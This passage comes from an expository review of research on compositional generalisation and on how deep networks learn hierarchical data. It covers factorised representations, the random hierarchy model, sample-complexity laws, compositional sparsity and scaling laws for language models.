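2. A probe trained on circles does the same for the line between the red and blue circles.
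3. Stability requires both probes to give the same scores, so the step from blue to red must be the same for squares and circles. The interaction term is therefore zero.
4. The colour score must not change when only the shape changes. Since the probe points along the colour step, the shape step must be at right angles to it.

The last step excludes the earlier example of a parallelogram, where a probe failed despite an alignment score of 1.

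Divisibility alone sets a minimum number of dimensions. For linear probes to read k factors correctly in every combination, the vectors need at least k dimensions, however many values each factor has. For instance, three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, one too few for the eight combinations of three two-valued factors. Ten factors with five values each need at least ten dimensions, although they have 9,765,625 combinations. In a stricter case, where a probe's score may take only two values, the minimum is 1 + k(n − 1) for factors with n values each, or 41 for those ten factors. The bound of k dimensions agrees with Olah's point that 20 neurons can store only 20 features if all combinations must be possible.

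Uselis and colleagues then measured how close pretrained models come to this geometry. They tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on three sets of images with known factors, keeping only the part of each vector that the probes used. Modelling each of these vectors as a sum, with one vector for each factor value, explained 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine was about 0.54 between steps within one factor and about 0.1 between steps for different factors. In an untrained network, the cosine between steps for different factors was 0.32, so training seems to bring the factors closer to right angles.

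They also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations left out. Probes were more accurate on models with more additive vectors in all three datasets, and the untrained network had the least additive vectors and the lowest accuracy. Comparing many separately trained models gives stronger evidence than comparing stages of a single training run. But a common cause, such as more varied training data, may make the better models both more additive and more accurate. The held-out combinations were also new only to the probes, and some may have resembled images in the models' training data.

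### The code in a layer and its use

Under the conditions of the theorem, the converse also holds, so additive vectors with factors at right angles are sufficient for generalisation. This does not contradict the experiments in which separate factors failed, because the theorem applies only if the vectors are additive for every combination, including new ones. The encoders in *Lost in Latent Space* did not meet this condition. The theorem also covers only identifying the factors with a linear probe. The decoders that failed with perfect inputs had to produce an image through several trained layers, and a linear probe cannot compute an exclusive-or of two factors from an additive code.

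The theorem does not imply that the β-VAE's separate latents are necessary either. The directions that represent factors can be at right angles without lining up with units, so a plain autoencoder could have the required geometry and still get a low disentanglement score.

Montero and colleagues suggested in 2021 that disentangled representations might be necessary but not sufficient for compositional generalisation, and that a network also needs a way to combine them while keeping them independent. The theorem supports the claim of necessity only for networks that meet its strict conditions. Stability is the most demanding of these, because two probes can classify every input correctly and still differ in their probabilities. In practice, an encoder is also usually trained once, on one dataset, and does not have to work with every permitted training set. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge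 both limits.

The layer at which a network needs a factorised code also depends on its readout. Uselis and colleagues count any nonlinear layers before the final linear one as part of the encoder, so their theorem applies only to the vectors that reach the final layer. A network that generalises well could therefore have a large interaction term at an earlier layer. The spot-drawing networks showed the reverse, with perfect separation at the input and failure at the output.

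Lepori and colleagues' harder task, which used two pairs of objects, required both separate codes for shape and colour and ordered stages of comparison. Either one alone did little to help with new combinations.

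## How deep networks learn hierarchical data

Bengio and colleagues expected hierarchy to reduce the number of training examples a network needs. To calculate the reduction, researchers need data whose hierarchy they know completely. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues created such data with the random hierarchy model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023).

### The random hierarchy model

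The model generates each input from the top down. It starts with one of n_c class labels, which expands into s features. Each of these expands into s lower-level features, and so on for L levels, until there are s^L features, which form the input. Every label and every feature has m possible expansions, and the model picks one at random each time. In a picture, for instance, an eye might expand into the edges of an open eye or those of a closed one. Cagnetta and colleagues call the different expansions of one feature synonyms. (The root and composite objects of Ferry and colleagues had only one form each.)

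The lists of expansions are also random, but they stay fixed for a given task, and no two features share an expansion. Anyone who knew the lists could therefore find the label by replacing each group of s features with the feature that produces it, and repeating until only the label remained.

Suppose there are eight classes and three levels, with eight possible features at each level. Each class label or feature can expand in eight ways, each giving two features at the next level. The label produces two features, then four, then eight, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 expansions. With eight classes and eight options for each expansion, there are 8 × 8⁷ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

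### Finding synonyms by counting

During training, a network receives only inputs and their labels, so it has to discover which pairs of features are synonyms. It can do so because the choice between synonyms is random and independent of the rest of the input. So if 20% of the inputs that begin with one pair have label 1, 20% of those that begin with its synonym also have label 1. The percentages usually differ between pairs that are not synonyms.

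In a small training set, chance variation hides these differences. A simplified version of the argument by Cagnetta and colleagues shows how many examples are enough:

1. From a given label to a given position in the input, there are m^L = 512 routes through the expansions. They end in 64 different pairs, so each pair has eight routes on average.
2. Because the lists are random, the number of routes varies between pairs by about √8, or 35% of the average. This is the signal that distinguishes one group of synonyms from another.
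3. There are 8 × 64 = 512 combinations of label and pair, so with P training examples, each combination occurs about P/512 times. Chance changes this count by a fraction of about 1/√(P/512). This is the noise.
4. The noise shrinks to the size of the signal when P/512 = 8, which gives P = 4,096.

With general values in place of these numbers, the result is

P* ≈ n_c · m^L

In the example, a network needs about 0.02% of the possible inputs. A fourth level would double the input length and raise the number of examples needed from 4,096 to 32,768, while the number of possible inputs would grow to about 281 trillion.

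Once a network has grouped the synonyms at the lowest level, it can treat each group as a single feature. The eight input features become four, and the network can then look for synonyms among pairs of these. Cagnetta and colleagues show that, in a simplified network, one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, gives synonyms the same representation if there are enough examples.

### Deep and shallow networks

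They then trained real networks and recorded how many examples it took to bring the error below a tenth of what guessing would give. For deep convolutional networks, the law held as they varied the number of classes, expansions and levels. Other conditions gave much worse results:

| Network and task | Result |
|---|---|
| Deep convolutional network | Needs about n_c·m^L examples |
| Deep fully connected network | Needs about s^L times as many |
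| Network with two layers | Needs a sizeable share of all possible inputs |
| Deep convolutional network, "lazy" training | Still makes errors after training on nearly all inputs |
| Deep convolutional network, no correlation between pairs and labels | Close to guessing after training on over 90% of inputs |

The two-layer networks did badly even though they only had to reach an error 30% lower than guessing would give. In lazy training, the weights barely move, so the network keeps its initial features, as in the kernel models of Lippl and Stachenfeld. Depth therefore helps only if training can change the features.

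For the last row, Cagnetta and colleagues chose the expansions so that every pair was equally common with every label. The data were just as hierarchical as before and the network had the right architecture, but counting no longer revealed the synonyms. Hierarchy lets a network learn from fewer examples only when the lower levels correlate with what the network has to predict.

To find out whether the successful networks had grouped the synonyms, they replaced all the pairs at one level with random synonyms and measured

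sensitivity = average squared change in a layer's vector ÷ average squared distance between the vectors of two random inputs

A sensitivity of 0 means the layer does not distinguish between synonyms. In a four-layer network trained on the task with 16.8 million inputs, the second and later layers became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, and the third and later layers became insensitive to swaps at the next level up. This happened at about the number of training examples at which the error fell.

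This is good evidence of hierarchical abstraction, because each layer receives input only from the layer before it. If the second layer gives all synonyms nearly the same vector, later layers cannot use the original pairs and must compute the label from more abstract features.

Contextual independence, however, comes from the design of these networks. Their first layer processes each pair separately and uses the same weights everywhere, so a pair has the same vector whatever surrounds it. The filters also match the groups in the data, so the network does not have to learn which features belong together. The fully connected networks had neither advantage and still learned the task, but in the example they would need about 33,000 training points instead of 4,096.

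### Compositional sparsity

The example's rules fit in three 64-entry tables, one per level, whereas a direct list of inputs and labels would have 16.8 million entries. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it can be built from simple pieces that each depend on only a few inputs, and the number of pieces grows at most polynomially with the total number of inputs, d.

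Deep networks can represent compositionally sparse functions efficiently. According to one theorem, approximating such a function of d inputs with an error of ε takes on the order of ε⁻ᵈ parameters in a network with one hidden layer, but only dε⁻² in a deep network whose connections follow the function's structure. With eight inputs and an error of 0.1, that is 100 million parameters compared with 800, ignoring constant factors. Researchers call the exponential growth in the first case the curse of dimensionality.

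Danhofer and colleagues also prove Poggio and Fraser's 2024 conjecture that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. They do this by rewriting any such calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates. Each gate has only a few inputs, and the number of gates grows polynomially.

This makes the theory very general, but it also limits what compositional sparsity can explain. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography depends), no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function from examples. Danhofer and colleagues cite this 1986 result and accept that compositional sparsity guarantees that a compact network exists, but not that training will find it. The random hierarchy model without correlations is a simple example, because its rules fit into tables as small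 as those of the version with correlations, but deep networks could not learn them.

Learning becomes feasible if each piece has its own training examples, provided the pieces are learnable. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that this is one reason writing out intermediate steps helps language models.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove, in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, that gradient descent can train a deep convolutional network on the random hierarchy model with correlations using roughly m^L examples, under mild conditions on the rules. They specify in advance which features form a group and train the network one layer at a time, whereas the experiments trained all layers together. They do not prove that shallow networks need exponentially more examples, so that claim still rests on experiments and informal arguments.

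### Transformers acquire the levels in order

Transformers have no built-in groups, so the four-layer transformer that Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained to restore hidden tokens in tree-generated sequences had to discover them. To follow how it did so, they used hierarchical filtering, which removes the upper levels of the tree from the data. They drew the symbols at a chosen level independently of each other, given the symbol at the top of the tree. Each symbol kept its original probability, and the levels below were generated as before. In a sequence of 16 tokens, filtering at the first, second or third level leaves strong correlations only within blocks of eight, four or two tokens, respectively.

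For each version of the data, an exact algorithm called belief propagation gives the best possible predictions by passing probabilities up and down the tree. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a transformer on the full data and compared its predictions with those of each version of the algorithm. Early in training, the predictions were closest to the version that treats tokens as independent given the top symbol. Later they were closest to the version that accounts for pairs, then blocks of four, and finally the whole tree. Accuracy on hidden tokens rose in corresponding steps.

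When the trained network was also tested on filtered data, which lacked the long-range correlations it had learned, its accuracy fell to that of an exact algorithm that wrongly assumes the full tree. There would be no particular reason to expect the same accuracy from a network that had only learned to do well on normal sequences.

Attention patterns also suggest a hierarchy, with early layers combining close neighbours and later ones combining larger blocks. Belief propagation normally makes one pass up the tree and another back down, which would take eight steps here, so it is surprising that four layers are enough. Garnier-Brun and colleagues proved that this is possible by designing a four-layer transformer that does both passes at once, but they do not claim that the trained network uses exactly this method.

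### How the training signal sets the cost

The convolutional networks learned synonyms at every level from about the same number of examples, whereas token prediction learns the lower levels from fewer examples than the higher ones. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, attribute the difference to the distance between a feature and the signal the network learns from. Each expansion between them that the network has not yet learned multiplies the number of examples needed by m.

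The lowest level is the hardest to learn when the training signal is the label at the top, and the others follow once the network has learned it. If the signal is instead a hidden token at the bottom, the lowest level is the easiest, because only three expansions connect a pair to a token in the neighbouring pair: the two that produced the pairs and the one above both. Each higher level is one expansion further from the tokens.

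A network can avoid this growing distance by predicting its own representations of hidden parts instead of the tokens. After learning the first level of features, it uses them both as input and as target, so the path always has three expansions. With eight classes, eight features per level, four expansions per feature and two features per expansion, the formulas give:

| What the network predicts | Examples needed | 3 levels | 6 levels |
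|---|---|---|---|
| Label | n_c·m^L | 512 | 32,768 |
| Hidden tokens | v·m^(L+1) | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| Its own representations | v·m³ | 512 | 512 |

Here v is the number of features per level, and the figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors. The last two methods recover the tree below the label but not the label itself. They also work only if some pairs are impossible. In the earlier example with eight expansions, every sequence is equally likely, so unlabelled data contain no information about the rules.

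Korchinski and colleagues proved the last formula for a procedure that groups synonyms level by level, and found nearly the same growth with m in a neural network built to imitate that procedure. Data2vec, an existing method that trains networks to predict their own representations, also followed the formula, although it was not designed to work level by level. All these tests used artificial data, so it is unknown how much the method would save on natural language.

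Architecture also affects how much data a network needs. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and Sclocchi (2025) found that convolutional networks improve faster than transformers as training data increases, because their local, repeated filters match the way the tree generates the data.

### Trees of different shapes

In all the models so far, every input has a tree of the same shape, so a network never has to work out where one phrase ends and the next begins. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, removed this restriction by letting features expand into either two or three others. Two neighbouring features may then form a pair, belong to the same triple or belong to different groups. English has similar ambiguities, as in "the complex houses",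 where "houses" can be a noun or a verb.

Counting still works, because true pairs correlate most strongly with the label. To find the triples, one first has to subtract the correlations that come from the pairs inside them. If each feature has m₂ expansions into pairs and m₃ into triples, and expands into a pair with probability p₂, the predicted number of examples is about

P* ≈ v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1) · (2/p₂²)^(L−1)

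As in the simpler model, each additional level multiplies the number of examples needed by a constant factor. Convolutional networks and transformers both followed the predicted growth in tests with two and three levels. A third network, which had the possible group sizes built in, needed far fewer examples than the transformer at three levels, although the number grew at the same rate. Parley and colleagues derive the formula for a counting algorithm and only conjecture that it applies to trained networks, so the evidence for trained networks comes mainly from the experiments. They tested only label prediction, not next-word prediction.

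### How far natural data fits

Even these more flexible trees have the same depth everywhere, whereas clauses in natural language can nest inside one another to varying depths. The models' assumption that exchanging synonyms never affects anything else is even less realistic, since replacing "bucket" with "pail" in "he kicked the bucket" destroys the idiom. A network that gave both words the same vector in an early layer could not recover the difference later.

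Cagnetta and colleagues roughly compared the law with results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. If images have three levels and each feature has between 5 and 15 expansions, the law predicts between 1,250 and about 34,000 examples, about as many as modern networks need. But they chose values that seemed reasonable instead of measuring them, and the predicted range is wide enough that agreement is not surprising.

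Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, allow a more specific test. Researchers add some noise to an image, let the model remove it and look at what has changed. In the random hierarchy model with many levels, the chance of recovering the original class drops suddenly at a threshold amount of noise, while low-level features change gradually. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) found the same pattern in ImageNet photographs. Above the threshold, the new image often showed an object of another class with details from the original, such as a jaguar with the ears and paws of the original dog.

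They measured the changes with an image classifier, treating its early layers as low-level features and its output as the class. This assumes that the classifier's layers correspond to levels in the images, which is part of what needs to be shown. They also mention other work that split images into wavelets (patterns at different scales) and did not find a tree, though the choice of wavelets may explain this.

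Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, tested a prediction that can be checked on text without a classifier. When a high-level feature changes, all the tokens below it should tend to change together, in blocks that are largest near the threshold. In Wikipedia articles, the blocks were largest at an intermediate amount of noise. Results for images agreed qualitatively. The researchers note that quantitative evidence of hierarchy in natural data is still scarce.

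The argument about signal and noise has also led to numerical predictions for language models. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured two properties of a text. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ). With P training tokens, the noise in the correlations is about 1/√P, so a model can only use context up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). The part of its prediction error that more data could remove should then shrink as

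P^(−γ/(2β))

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple stories written by GPT models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

Ten times as much data should therefore remove about 35% of the avoidable error on TinyStories and 28% on WikiText. Small transformers trained from scratch on these texts improved at close to the predicted rates, even though the formula was not fitted to their learning curves. The usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while the largest current models accept more than 100,000. The formula also doesn't involve trees, so its success supports the account of learning from correlations more directly than the idea that language is hierarchical.
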